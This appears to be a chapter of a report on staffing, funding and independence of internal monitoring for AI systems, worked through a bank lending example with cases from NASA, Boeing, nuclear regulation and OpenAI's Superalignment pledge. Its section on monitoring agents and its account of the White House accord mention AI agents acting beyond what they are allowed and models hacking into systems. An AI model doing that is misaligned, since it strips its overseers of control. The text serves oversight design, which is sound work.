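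Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer belongs to the first line, which makes decisions, or the second, which challenges them. Anthropic added to the doubt in October 2024 when it gave the role to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. A founder has more influence than a compliance manager and can probably get what he asks for. But someone who leads research on new models and also approves them is partly checking his own work.

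The scores are also becoming outdated, because companies often revise these documents. Anthropic adopted a third version of its policy in February 2026, which puts more weight on published risk reports, so SaferAI's figures apply to the previous version. Some companies had weakened commitments in earlier revisions without a clear justification. A bank can also change its statement of responsibilities, but it has to inform a regulator when it does.

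AI companies' named officers also lack an outside forum in Bovens's sense. No regulator approves the Responsible Scaling Officer or can ban him from the industry. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, but the company pays them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is closer to the aviation rule. Companies that sign it promise to assign responsibility for severe risks to particular people and to give them suitable staff, money and computing power, but the code does not make those people personally liable.

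Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company combining the best governance practices already found among the twelve companies would score 75%, while the median score is 20%. Most of the practices a typical company lacks are therefore already in use at a competitor, which makes it hard to argue that naming a risk officer is impractical.

### The scapegoat objection

Naming one person invites everybody else to blame her. The executive could end up like the worker in Elish's moral crumple zone, taking the anger while the board, the vendor and the colleagues who cut her budget carry on as before. Abarca's case lends this some support, because one man paid a personal fine after a large project failed for many reasons, in several companies.

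The best reply is that she should not have the name without the authority and the budget. Before an executive accepts responsibility for the lending product, she and the bank can check whether she would be able to do the following without a colleague's permission:

- suspend the product, even in a month when the bank is short of its lending target;
- pay for tests and for staff to monitor the results;
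- see the vendor's test results and the applicants' complaints;
- report to the board if the chief executive overrules her.

If she cannot, the bank should give her these powers or name someone who already has them. Aviation rules require the second item, and the Park doctrine treats a complete lack of power as a defence. The Senior Managers Regime links accountability to power less directly. An executive who asked for £40,000 of testing and was refused can use the refusal as evidence that she took reasonable steps, and the regulator can then ask whoever refused to explain the decision. This gives her a good reason to make such requests in writing.

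Giving the executive authority only partly meets the objection. An executive with every power on the list may still have to answer for an error that nobody could have found, so some good candidates will turn the job down. Others may take it and then refuse useful products, because the regulator will never ask about the parent who would have got a loan from a better system. The Treasury Committee's evidence that fear of liability may be slowing adoption suggests that this problem is real, although firms that dislike a rule have an interest in claiming that it slows adoption.

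A reasonable-steps standard limits this drawback better than Park's rule does, because an executive who checked carefully can expect to keep her job when something unforeseeable happens. It also lets the regulator pursue more than one person. If the finance director refused to pay for the test and the head of lending launched the product anyway, both had a chance to prevent the wrongful refusals, and the regulator can ask both why they did not.

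## What an internal monitoring team does and what it costs

An executive who answers for a lending product cannot read 2,000 decisions a day, so she depends on a monitoring team to read some of them, notice when the pattern of refusals changes and tell her in time to act. The White House accord and the EU's code of practice both include promises of such teams at AI developers, but neither gives a staffing figure. A rough figure for a bank is fairly easy to work out.

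### The three lines model

In the bank's three lines model, the lending department is the first line because it uses the product and profits from it. The second line is a risk function, which sets limits and challenges the lending department's choices. The third line is internal audit, which checks both and reports to the board. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, promoted this arrangement in 2013 as the "three lines of defence" and renamed it the "three lines model" in 2020.

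A monitoring team normally belongs to the second line. Suppose a lending manager decides that red cases need no review by an analyst. The team might object that nobody would then notice wrongful refusals. An internal auditor would check whether the team raised its objection, whether anybody answered it, and whether the team reads as many cases as it reports. The auditor would not rerun the team's analysis.

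In *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2022), Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI suggested how AI developers could use the three lines of defense framework. Researchers, product teams and their managers would form the first line, risk, legal and compliance staff the second, and internal auditors the third. Schuett expected the main benefits to be fewer gaps between teams, better risk management and more effective board oversight of managers. For example, researchers might test an AI model for dangerous abilities while security staff protect it from theft, and each group might assume that the other checks what happens when customers connect the model to live systems. Writing down each group's responsibilities would show that neither had been assigned that check.

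In a second paper, *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), Schuett argued that dangerous abilities can appear without anyone noticing, and that a board hears about them mainly from the managers it is supposed to oversee. Internal auditors could give the board a more accurate picture, find practices that do not work, and hear from whistleblowers. He also warned that audits slow people down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that auditors find only the problems they are able to recognise.

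The last drawback, competition with research teams for skilled staff, may be the hardest to fix. An accountant can confirm that somebody signed off a safety test, but judging whether the test would have caught a dangerous model takes skills that research teams also need. Many developers have yet to face this problem, since seven of the twelve safety frameworks in the SaferAI study scored zero on internal audit.

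### Model risk management in American banks

Banks were checking mathematical models long before they bought AI products. In 2011, American regulators set out how to do this in guidance known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2. They kept its central idea of "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by experts who understand the model, are independent enough to stay objective, and have enough influence to get the model changed.

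These experts normally validate a model before its first use. They examine its design and data, compare its predictions with what happened, and keep monitoring it as customers and markets change. A bank may start using a model before validation is complete if it has an urgent business need, but should then limit the use or watch it more closely. The Federal Reserve accepts that a bank may never see the code or training data behind a vendor's product, but still describes sound practice as understanding the product's design and performance and checking its results. The agencies also expect a bank's procedures to specify the resources for monitoring, which few other documents on AI oversight mention.

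The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Their definition of a model excludes purely rule-based software, which probably includes many of the if-then lending systems that the HIIG researchers found. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents, so a lending product built on a general-purpose model would probably fall outside the guidance. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin to national banks from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

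*Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, a commentary in American Banker, argues that the agencies were right to stop applying a framework that did not suit language models, but took a risk by putting nothing in its place. Examiners would still ask banks how they test and challenge generative AI. The consultancy KPMG sees a chance to shorten the list of models, automate more of the monitoring and save expert validators for the riskiest systems. That would be cheaper, but a bank that takes a system off its list may not notice when staff start using it for something important.

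Regulators have since filled part of the gap. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and that in September their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for inspecting AI. In November the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its own examiners on "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI. The framework covers credit decisions and applies mainly to generative AI and agents. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), stresses that the framework sets no requirements for banks. The framework does, however, show what examiners may ask. An American bank using the lending product should therefore prepare to explain its monitoring, although no rule sets how much monitoring is enough.

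### The monitoring cycle

The team starts by listing the AI systems the bank uses and recording each one's purpose, owner, supplier and current version. A department that starts ranking loan applications with an assistant meant for drafting letters may not think to report it, so the team should also check purchase records and network traffic.

The team then sets thresholds in advance for what counts as a problem. Suppose 1,200 of the 60,000 people who apply each month have recently returned from parental leave, and the bank normally refuses 25% of this group. Chance alone would give the monthly refusal rate a standard deviation of about 1.25 percentage points. An alert set at 29% would go off by chance about once in 120 years, but would catch a doubling of refusals in the first month. If the team tracks fifty groups of this size, it should expect a false alert roughly every two and a half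 years. Setting the threshold early also makes it harder for a manager to justify a rate of 35% as normal.

The bank also needs to log each decision, including the application data, the colour, the product's version, the cut-offs in force and any change a person made. Without the version number, nobody can tell whether refusals rose because the vendor had updated the model. The bank needs a way to tell who has been on leave, perhaps from payslips, but privacy law may limit how it uses that information.

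An alert works only if somebody thought to track the right group. To find problems nobody anticipated, analysts also read a random sample of decisions. Ideally they judge each application before they see the colour, so that it cannot sway them.

When the alert about returning parents goes off, the team has to find out why. The vendor may have changed the product, a data feed may have broken, or a cheaper competitor may have attracted the applicants with the best finances. Running last year's applications through the current version would help separate these explanations. Pairs of test applications that differ only in the leave would then show whether the product reacts to it.

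Escalation means getting the finding to somebody who can act on it. The bank might require the team to tell the executive within two days and to send all red cases from returning parents to an analyst in the meantime. A case at JPMorgan Chase shows how escalation can fail even when the thresholds work. US Senate investigators found that one JPMorgan unit breached its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. Managers largely ignored the breaches or raised the limits, and JPMorgan went on to lose about $6 billion.

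Finally, when the vendor delivers a corrected version, the team confirms the repair by repeating the paired test and then reading new cases from returning parents. If it finds no errors in 59 consecutive cases, it can be 95% confident that the error rate in this group is now below 5%. The team also has to search the logs for people the bank has already wrongly refused, because correcting the product does not reverse those refusals.

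### How many decisions to read

Suppose each decision has the same small chance p of being wrong. The chance that n randomly chosen decisions contain no error at all is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, the team needs

1 − (1 − p)^n ≥ 0.95, and so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For rare errors, this comes to about 3/p. If 0.5% of decisions are wrong, the exact number is 598 cases, or about 600. At 20 minutes each, 600 cases take 200 hours a month. A sampled case takes longer than a routine ten-minute review because the analyst works through the whole file. After holidays, training and meetings, an analyst might have 135 hours a month for reading, so the bank needs about one and a half analysts. The costs below assume £80,000 a year per analyst, including pension and office space.

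| Share of decisions that are wrong | Cases to read each month | Hours | Analysts | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 20 | 0.15 | £12,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 100 | 0.7 | £59,000 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 199 | 1.5 | £120,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 998 | 7.4 | £590,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 9,985 | 74 | £5.9 million |

Finding an error that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as much work. A frontier developer worried about one dangerous conversation in a million would have to read three million conversations for the same assurance. At 20 minutes each, that would take about 7,400 people a month.

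This assurance is also limited. If the bank's analysts read 600 cases and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.5%. At 60,000 decisions a month, an error rate just under that would mean almost 300 wrong decisions.

The team can read far fewer cases if it has an idea of where errors are likely. Suppose the product makes errors only on people returning from leave, who make up 2% of applicants, and gets a quarter of their cases wrong. The overall error rate is still 0.5%, so a random sample needs 598 cases. But if the team samples only people returning from leave, 11 cases give it the same 95% chance of seeing an error, and an analyst can read them in under four hours. This is a good reason to put someone on the team who has worked in lending, or to let the team read customers' complaints.

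Reading cases is only part of the job. A plausible annual budget for the lending product looks like this:

| Work | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Reading sampled decisions | 600 a month, 1.5 analysts | £120,000 |
| Investigating alerts and complaints | 40 a month at 4 hours each, 1.2 analysts | £95,000 |
| Building and maintaining logs and automated checks | 1 engineer | £80,000 |
| Inventory, thresholds and reports | Half an analyst | £40,000 |
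| Paired test applications | One round a year | £40,000 |
| Software and storage | | £25,000 |
| **Total** | **4.2 staff** | **£400,000** |

The total is about 56p for each of the bank's 720,000 decisions a year. At an error rate of 0.5%, the bank makes 3,600 errors a year. If each one is a wrongful refusal that loses the bank £500 in profit, the errors cost it £1.8 million a year, and the team would pay for itself by preventing 800 of them. A bank with a tenth of the applicants would find the team harder to justify, because its analysts would still need to read about 600 cases a month for the same assurance. Small banks that use the same product might do better to share the cost of testing it.

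### What automated monitoring can replace

Software can compare refusal rates across all 60,000 decisions in a few seconds, which no team of analysts could do. It can also detect missing data, an unannounced version change, or a sudden shift in the ages of applicants. Automated checks are faster and cheaper than having analysts read the decisions, but only for patterns that somebody has thought to look for.

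Software can also help choose which cases people read. Suppose 0.1% of decisions are wrong, or 60 a month, and an automated checker flags 90% of the wrong decisions and 2% of the sound ones. It would flag 54 wrong decisions and about 1,200 sound ones. Reading them all would take 418 hours a month, or the work of about three analysts. With random sampling, the bank would need more than seven analysts just to be fairly sure of seeing one error. The checker is worth having, but only about one flag in 23 is a real error, so analysts may start to skim.

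The checker finds only the kinds of errors its designers had in mind. If it runs on the same general-purpose model as the lending product, it may share the product's tendency to treat a year of leave as a sign of risk. The team therefore still needs to read some cases the checker did not flag, which it gets from the random sample.

A bank learns whether approved borrowers repay, but not whether refused applicants would have, and neither software nor analysts can fully make up for that missing evidence. Comparing predictions with outcomes, which the Federal Reserve treats as part of validation, can therefore reveal bad loans much more easily than good applicants the bank refused. A lender can approve a few borderline applicants at random and see whether they repay, but it must accept losses on some of them.

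### Monitoring an agent

Suppose the bank replaces its traffic-light product with an agent that requests and checks applicants' documents, decides on an offer, sends the contract and pays out the money. The team then has to monitor the agent's actions as well as its decisions.

| Step | A product that scores | An agent that acts |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Purpose, owner and version | Also what the agent can open, change, send or spend, and who can start it |
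| Thresholds | Refusal and error rates | Also forbidden actions, where a single case triggers an alert |
| Logs | Application data, colour and version | Every action in order, stored where the agent cannot edit the record |
| Sampling | One decision | A whole chain of actions |
| Investigation | Run the same application again | Run it many times, because the agent may act differently each time |
| Escalation | Within days | Within minutes, to someone on duty who can halt the agent |
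| Repair | Correct the product and review past refusals | Also reverse payments, withdraw messages and change exposed passwords |

Longer chains of steps contain more errors. If an agent takes 40 steps for each application and gets 99.9% of them right, about 4% of applications still contain a mistake. Many of these mistakes would be harmless, so the team must read each chain closely enough to tell which ones matter. If this takes an hour per case instead of 20 minutes, the monthly sample of 600 cases needs about four and a half analysts.

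A technically simple agent can need more monitoring than a sophisticated one. For example, the OCC says an agent that follows fixed rules but can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. Its examiners may therefore look at what could go wrong and how much an agent can do on its own. In the framework, a person "in the loop" approves an action before it happens. A person "on the loop" watches and must have the authority and practical ability to intervene, according to Morrison Foerster.

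A monitor's ability to limit the damage from a fault depends on how fast the agent acts. If an agent makes 50 payments a minute and the monitor takes three minutes to notice a fault and stop it, 150 payments will go out first. A built-in cap of five payments a minute would reduce this to 15. For fast agents, such a cap can do more good than adding another monitor.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House accord, whose formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is part of SpaceX. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four layers. Each company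 promises to:

1. run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
2. "empower an internal team" to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that somebody fixes any problems;
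3. work with an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
4. give an independent committee of the board the job of overseeing this work and receiving reports from the teams and auditors.

The accord contained no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies agreed on five dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December.

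| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up the internal team | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent board committee meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The companies face no penalty under the accord if they miss these dates. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was only a start. Journalists and investors can at least check whether the companies meet their public deadlines.

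The companies made no promise about the team's budget. The closest wording in the second layer is "empower", and none of the five deadlines concerns staff numbers, money or computing time. A company could meet the December deadline by giving the job to three people who already have other work.

The team's job is also unclear. In the September text, its task is to check whether the company's monitoring works, which is close to internal audit. In the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026), the companies agreed to form a team and hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which sounds more like the second line. If one small group does both, it will be checking its own work. The team is due a month before the minimum standards, so its members may spend January helping to write the rules they will later apply.

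### The EU's code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and published in July 2025, covers roles and resources in more detail. Its safety chapter applies to developers whose models could cause severe, large-scale harm. They promise to assign four kinds of responsibility: overseeing how the company handles severe risks, managing those risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving the board assurance that it is adequate.

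The last three correspond fairly closely to the three lines. The code also describes an arrangement that the authorities will presume to be good enough. Under it, the heads of research or product manage the risks their own work creates. A different senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, is in charge of monitoring and cannot also run research or product development. A head of internal audit, or an equivalent, provides the assurance.

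Companies that sign also promise that their management will oversee the resources given to the people with these responsibilities. The code lists staff, money, access to information and computing power. Computing power matters more for a frontier developer than for a bank. Without it, a monitoring team can read the research department's test reports but cannot run a different test when it doubts the results.

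| | White House accord | Safety chapter of the EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Division of work | Controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | Oversight, risk management, monitoring and assurance, each with named roles |
| Resources | The company will "empower" the team | Management oversees staff, money, information and computing power |
| Amounts | None | None; resources must be appropriate to the risk |
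| If a company falls short | No penalty | No penalty in the code itself, but the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The code is voluntary too, but companies can sign it to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines since August 2026. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Meta still has to comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

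"Appropriate" is open to argument. The Commission could ask how a company decided that its team was large enough, and a calculation like the one for the lending product would be a reasonable answer. The company would have to state how rare a failure it wants to detect, how many cases its staff read and what share of the errors they recognise. An official could then challenge any of these numbers, which is more useful than debating in general terms whether the team is adequate.

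### Whether the team becomes paperwork

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditing can turn into a ritual. When auditors struggle to judge the work itself, they check whether the organisation has a system for checking it, and the organisation learns to produce the documents auditors want. Monitoring AI seems especially prone to this because very few people can tell whether a test would have detected a dangerous model, while anyone can count completed test reports.

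The British parliamentary commission that proposed stricter rules for senior bankers in 2013 also criticized the three lines model, saying it had given banks "a wholly misplaced sense of security". The commission said that responsibilities were blurred and that risk, compliance and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people making money. AI companies may have the same problem. Duball relays a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about model cybersecurity months before the intrusion into Hugging Face, while executives pressed for faster testing.

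Some studies link stronger monitoring teams to better outcomes. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) scored large American banking groups on the strength of their risk management, using measures such as whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive and how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. Groups with stronger risk management before the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans during it and a lower risk of extreme losses. Matthew Ege (2015) found less management misconduct at companies whose internal auditors were more competent and objective.

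Neither study is about AI, and neither proves that the risk staff or the auditors caused the better results, since a cautious board might both hire strong risk staff and avoid risky loans. But their findings fit the commission's criticism. Almost every large bank had a risk function in 2008, so having one cannot explain why some did better than others, though the skill and standing of its staff might.

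A bank can plant errors to find out whether its monitoring team is catching problems or only completing paperwork. Airport security services do this by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens and by sending investigators through checkpoints with mock weapons. American investigators got past the screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, according to results that became public in 2015. The checkpoints were fully staffed and following a procedure, and only a test like this could show how little the screeners were catching.

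At the bank, internal audit could add 20 wrongful refusals to the monthly sample without telling the analysts which ones. If the analysts catch 14, they recognise about 70% of the errors they read, though with only 20 planted cases the true figure could be from about 46% to 88%. At 70%, the team would have to read 855 cases a month instead of 598 to keep its 95% chance of catching a real error. That takes about two analysts instead of one and a half, unless better training raises the share of errors they recognise.

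## Protecting the monitoring team's budget and independence

The lending product's monitoring team costs about £400,000 a year, and the faults it finds delay launches and reduce lending. If the head of lending funds the team and decides who gets promoted, she is paying people to make her own targets harder to meet, which can weaken the monitoring even if she is honest.

### Why monitors give way

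Imagine that an analyst on the team suspects a new version of the product of wrongly refusing parents who return from leave. She puts the chance that she is right at 30%. The head of lending wants to launch this month and also decides the analyst's £8,000 bonus. The analyst might weigh her options like this:

- If she objects, she has a 40% chance of losing the bonus, so objecting costs her £3,200 on average.
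- If she keeps quiet, she suffers only if the fault is real and somebody later traces it to her silence. With a 10% chance of that and £30,000 of pay and prospects at stake, silence costs her 0.3 × 0.1 × £30,000 = £900.

Silence is cheaper for her, whatever the fault may cost the applicants. Objecting is the cheaper choice only if

r × B < p × d × L

Here r is the chance that objecting costs her the bonus B, p is the chance that the fault is real, d is the chance that someone discovers her silence, and L is what she then loses. The bank can change r and d. It might lower r by having someone outside the lending department set her bonus, and raise d by having internal audit plant errors in the cases she reads. She does better by objecting if either r falls below about 11% or d rises above about 36%.

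Many people object anyway out of conscience, which the formula leaves out. But a conscientious analyst can give way without noticing. In 1995 the economist Linda Babcock and three colleagues gave students the file from a real road accident case and offered them money for correctly guessing what a judge would award. Students assigned to argue for the injured person guessed about $14,500 more, on average, than students assigned to the other side. The gap was about half as large when students learned their side only after reading the file. An analyst who already thinks of herself as part of the lending department may likewise read the evidence about parental leave and sincerely find it weak.

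Promotion makes the problem worse over time. A head of lending prefers to promote analysts who seem reasonable to her, so after five years the senior people on the team may be those who rarely objected.

### A separate budget: NASA after Columbia

In a bad year, the head of lending may need to save money quickly. Dismissing loan officers would reduce the number of loans the bank makes that quarter, but nobody would see a difference if she halved the number of cases the monitoring team reads. With an error rate of 0.5%, reading 299 cases a month instead of 598 raises the team's chance of missing every error from 5% to 22%. In a month when they miss every error, the analysts still report that they found nothing wrong.

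The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing. At the time, NASA's safety offices got their money from the programmes and projects they checked, so a project manager could decide how much checking to buy.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) recommended that NASA set up an independent technical authority for the shuttle. The authority would write the technical standards, and nobody else could grant exceptions to them. It would decide which events counted as anomalies and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The board also wanted headquarters to take direct charge of the shuttle's safety staff and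 give them their own resources.

The power to define an anomaly matters. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board, in a report by Warwick for the aviation magazine Flight International. The same applies to the lending product, because a head of lending who can move the alert from a refusal rate of 29% to one of 40% can weaken monitoring without cutting the team's budget.

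At first, NASA did much of what the board asked. In 2005 its chief engineer began issuing "warrants" to named experts, each of whom took charge of the technical requirements for one engineering discipline or one system, such as the shuttle's propulsion. The experts charged their hours to a central fund and did not report to programme managers. They had the same authority as those managers on questions of human safety, and either side could take a disagreement to headquarters.

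The warrants lasted about a year. A new administrator then moved the authority into the existing engineering departments at NASA's centres around the country, under the centres' directors. This was meant to give the authority to people who did the technical work and to make clear who was responsible for it. NASA kept the separate funding, which its *Technical Authority FAQs* describe as independent of any programme or project. But a centre's director also wants the centre to win and keep projects, so the arrangement is less independent than the one the board described. The programme manager also stays responsible for safety, according to NASA's *Office of Chief Engineer*.

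More than twenty years after the accident, an outside panel that advises NASA on safety still lists independence from cost and schedule pressure as a principle of technical authority, along with consistent standards, adequate resources and lasting support from leaders, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026). The panel was particularly worried about resources. Budget cuts were about to leave NASA with its smallest staff since 1960, and the panel warned that the agency was losing the technical oversight it needed, according to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*. A separate budget stops a programme manager from cutting the funding of the people who check the programme, but it doesn't protect them when the whole organisation has less to spend.

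### OpenAI's computing pledge

Safety staff at a frontier developer need computing power as much as salaries. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who already led its alignment research. The team would try to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI said it would give this work 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over the four years.

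Both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That month Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI broke up the team and said it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research.

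OpenAI's pledge was weaker than it sounded, even before it was broken. It covered only a share of the computing capacity "secured to date", which meant mid-2023. If that capacity was 100 units, the team's share was 20. If the company then doubled its capacity every year, it would have 800 units after three years, and the team's 20 units would be 2.5% of the total. The pledge also had no yearly schedule, so OpenAI could have postponed most of the computing until the fourth year without clearly breaking its word.

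A stronger pledge would state what total the percentage is based on, how much the team gets each quarter, and who outside the company will see the usage records. It would also reserve the computing power in advance, because a team that has to request each block competes with the next product launch every time, and the people deciding usually have a launch date to meet.

### Fixed safety budgets

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than twenty colleagues argued in *Science* in May 2024 that large technology companies and public funders should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1 to 3% of AI publications concerned safety.

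The main documents since then have not adopted the idea. None of the EU's code of practice, the White House accord and California's SB 53 sets an amount for developers to spend on safety.

One reason may be that there is no agreement on what counts as safety spending. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. Under the proposal, a company with a research budget of $3 billion would have to spend $1 billion on safety, and it could cover $700 million of that by relabelling work it already planned to do. The safety money also need not pay for any monitoring. A company could publish alignment papers while employing nobody to check what its deployed models do.

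A percentage of lending income is a poor guide to what a monitoring team's work costs. If the bank's loan applications halved, a budget set that way would roughly halve too, but the team would still need to read almost as many cases. It makes more sense to base the budget on the cost of the work and forbid cuts during the year unless the board agrees to them in writing.

Still, supporters of a fixed share are right that it is harder to negotiate down than a budget based on the task, even though it is cruder. A task-based budget depends on assumptions, such as how rare an error the team should be able to find, and a finance director can dispute each of them every year. A company could combine the two by estimating the cost of the task and setting a modest percentage as a minimum.

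### A reporting line outside the product team

Funding lets the team run its tests, but someone has to act on the results. If the team's findings go to the head of lending first, she can delay them, soften them or keep asking for more evidence until after the launch.

NASA runs two chains of command, one for programmes and one for the engineering and safety staff who check them, and they meet only at the top of the agency. Griffin (2013), in *The Role of Governance*, defends this arrangement, which he oversaw as NASA's administrator. Programme managers want to finish on time and within budget, while engineers want to do things perfectly whatever the cost. He argues that if either group reported to the other, it would always be overruled, which would harm the project or the agency.

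The arrangement faced a serious test in 2006, before shuttle flight STS-121. Programme managers decided to launch, but the other chain appealed because foam might again come off the fuel tank, this time from a different part. The two sides could not agree at any lower level, so the appeal reached Griffin. He sided with the programme, and the shuttle flew safely that July.

Griffin considers this a success for the system, because a decision of that size deserved the attention of the agency's top management. The engineers lost the argument, though, and one safe flight cannot show whether their worry was sound. Their separate reporting line gave them a hearing, and it meant that the person who overruled them knew exactly what their objections were. If the flight had ended badly, he could not have claimed that nobody had told him. Thompson found that officials use that excuse too easily.

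American nuclear regulation takes a similar approach. A reactor's quality assurance staff check that parts such as welds and pumps meet their specifications. Under rules dating from 1970, these staff must have enough authority and organisational freedom to identify problems, recommend solutions and verify that the solutions are carried out. They must also report to managers senior enough to give them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations" (quoted in a staff presentation, NRC 2009). A reprint by CustomsMobile shows that the rule was still in force in August 2026.

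The last five words of that passage make the rule workable because they allow quality assurance staff to have budgets and deadlines like everyone else, but safety must take priority when they conflict. The rule does not require a particular organisation chart. An inspector can ask whether a particular manager could realistically have stopped a particular job.

The rule has not always been enough. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid, which had been leaking for years, had eaten a large cavity in the reactor's steel lid. In one place only a steel lining less than a centimetre thick held back the reactor's high-pressure water. The owner had persuaded the NRC to let the plant keep running for some weeks before inspecting the lid. The owner's own investigators later concluded that the plant had put production ahead of safety. A separate company analysis examined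 the failure of quality assurance to prevent the damage, even though its staff had, on paper, the freedom the rule required.

NRC proposals would let plants choose a different quality assurance standard that is closer to international practice. The proposals are part of a package of 17 measures, which Power Magazine describes as the agency's most visible step so far under a May 2025 presidential order to revise its rules wholesale. A plant that chose the new standard would no longer have to meet the old wording on independence, so the protection of independence there would depend largely on what the new standard requires.

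At the bank, the monitoring team could report to the chief risk officer, provided that his own bonus does not depend on how much the bank lends. If it does, the same conflict of interest remains at a higher level of management.

### Access to information: the Boeing 737 MAX

An independent team can still fail if it never sees the evidence. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, some Boeing employees had seen important evidence but had good reason to keep quiet about it.

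The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets manufacturers such as Boeing appoint some of their own employees to approve designs on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft better than any visiting official could, but Boeing pays and promotes them. They used to report directly to FAA staff, but from 2009 they reported through managers at Boeing.

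Both crashes involved MCAS, new software that could push the aircraft's nose down because of a single faulty sensor. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. A House committee found in 2020 that Boeing had not shared this with the FAA, and that several of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA had known about it.

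The committee also obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the delegated employees who responded, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey covered only one company, and those who responded may differ from those who did not, but Boeing had this warning two years before the first crash.

At the end of 2020, Congress passed a law that gave the FAA a say in who gets these jobs, allowed the employees to contact FAA staff directly, and made it illegal for managers to interfere with their work. An expert panel that reviewed Boeing for the FAA reported in 2024 that the company's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still punish employees by limiting their salaries or ranking them higher on the list to be furloughed.

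The bank's monitoring team should be able to open the decision logs, customer complaints and vendor's test results without asking anyone in lending. If the team has to request each file, the lending department learns what the team is investigating and can delay handing the files over. Any contractual right to the vendor's test results should therefore belong to the monitoring team as well as to the department that bought the product.

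### Security against dismissal: data protection officers

European law combines four protections for a different kind of monitor, the data protection officer. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires public bodies and many companies to appoint an officer to check how they handle personal data. The employer must give the officer the necessary resources and access to the data and operations. It may not tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise them for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management. Breaking these rules can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of the organisation's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

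In 2023, 25 European data protection authorities jointly investigated whether data protection officers had enough resources and independence, and received more than 17,000 replies. In the results, published in January 2024, most officers considered themselves adequately skilled and resourced, and most said that nobody instructed them on how to do their job. But the authorities also found that some officers had too little money or time, some had conflicting duties, and some did not report to top management. People may hesitate to tell a regulator that their own employer is breaking the law, so the true position is probably somewhat worse than the replies suggest.

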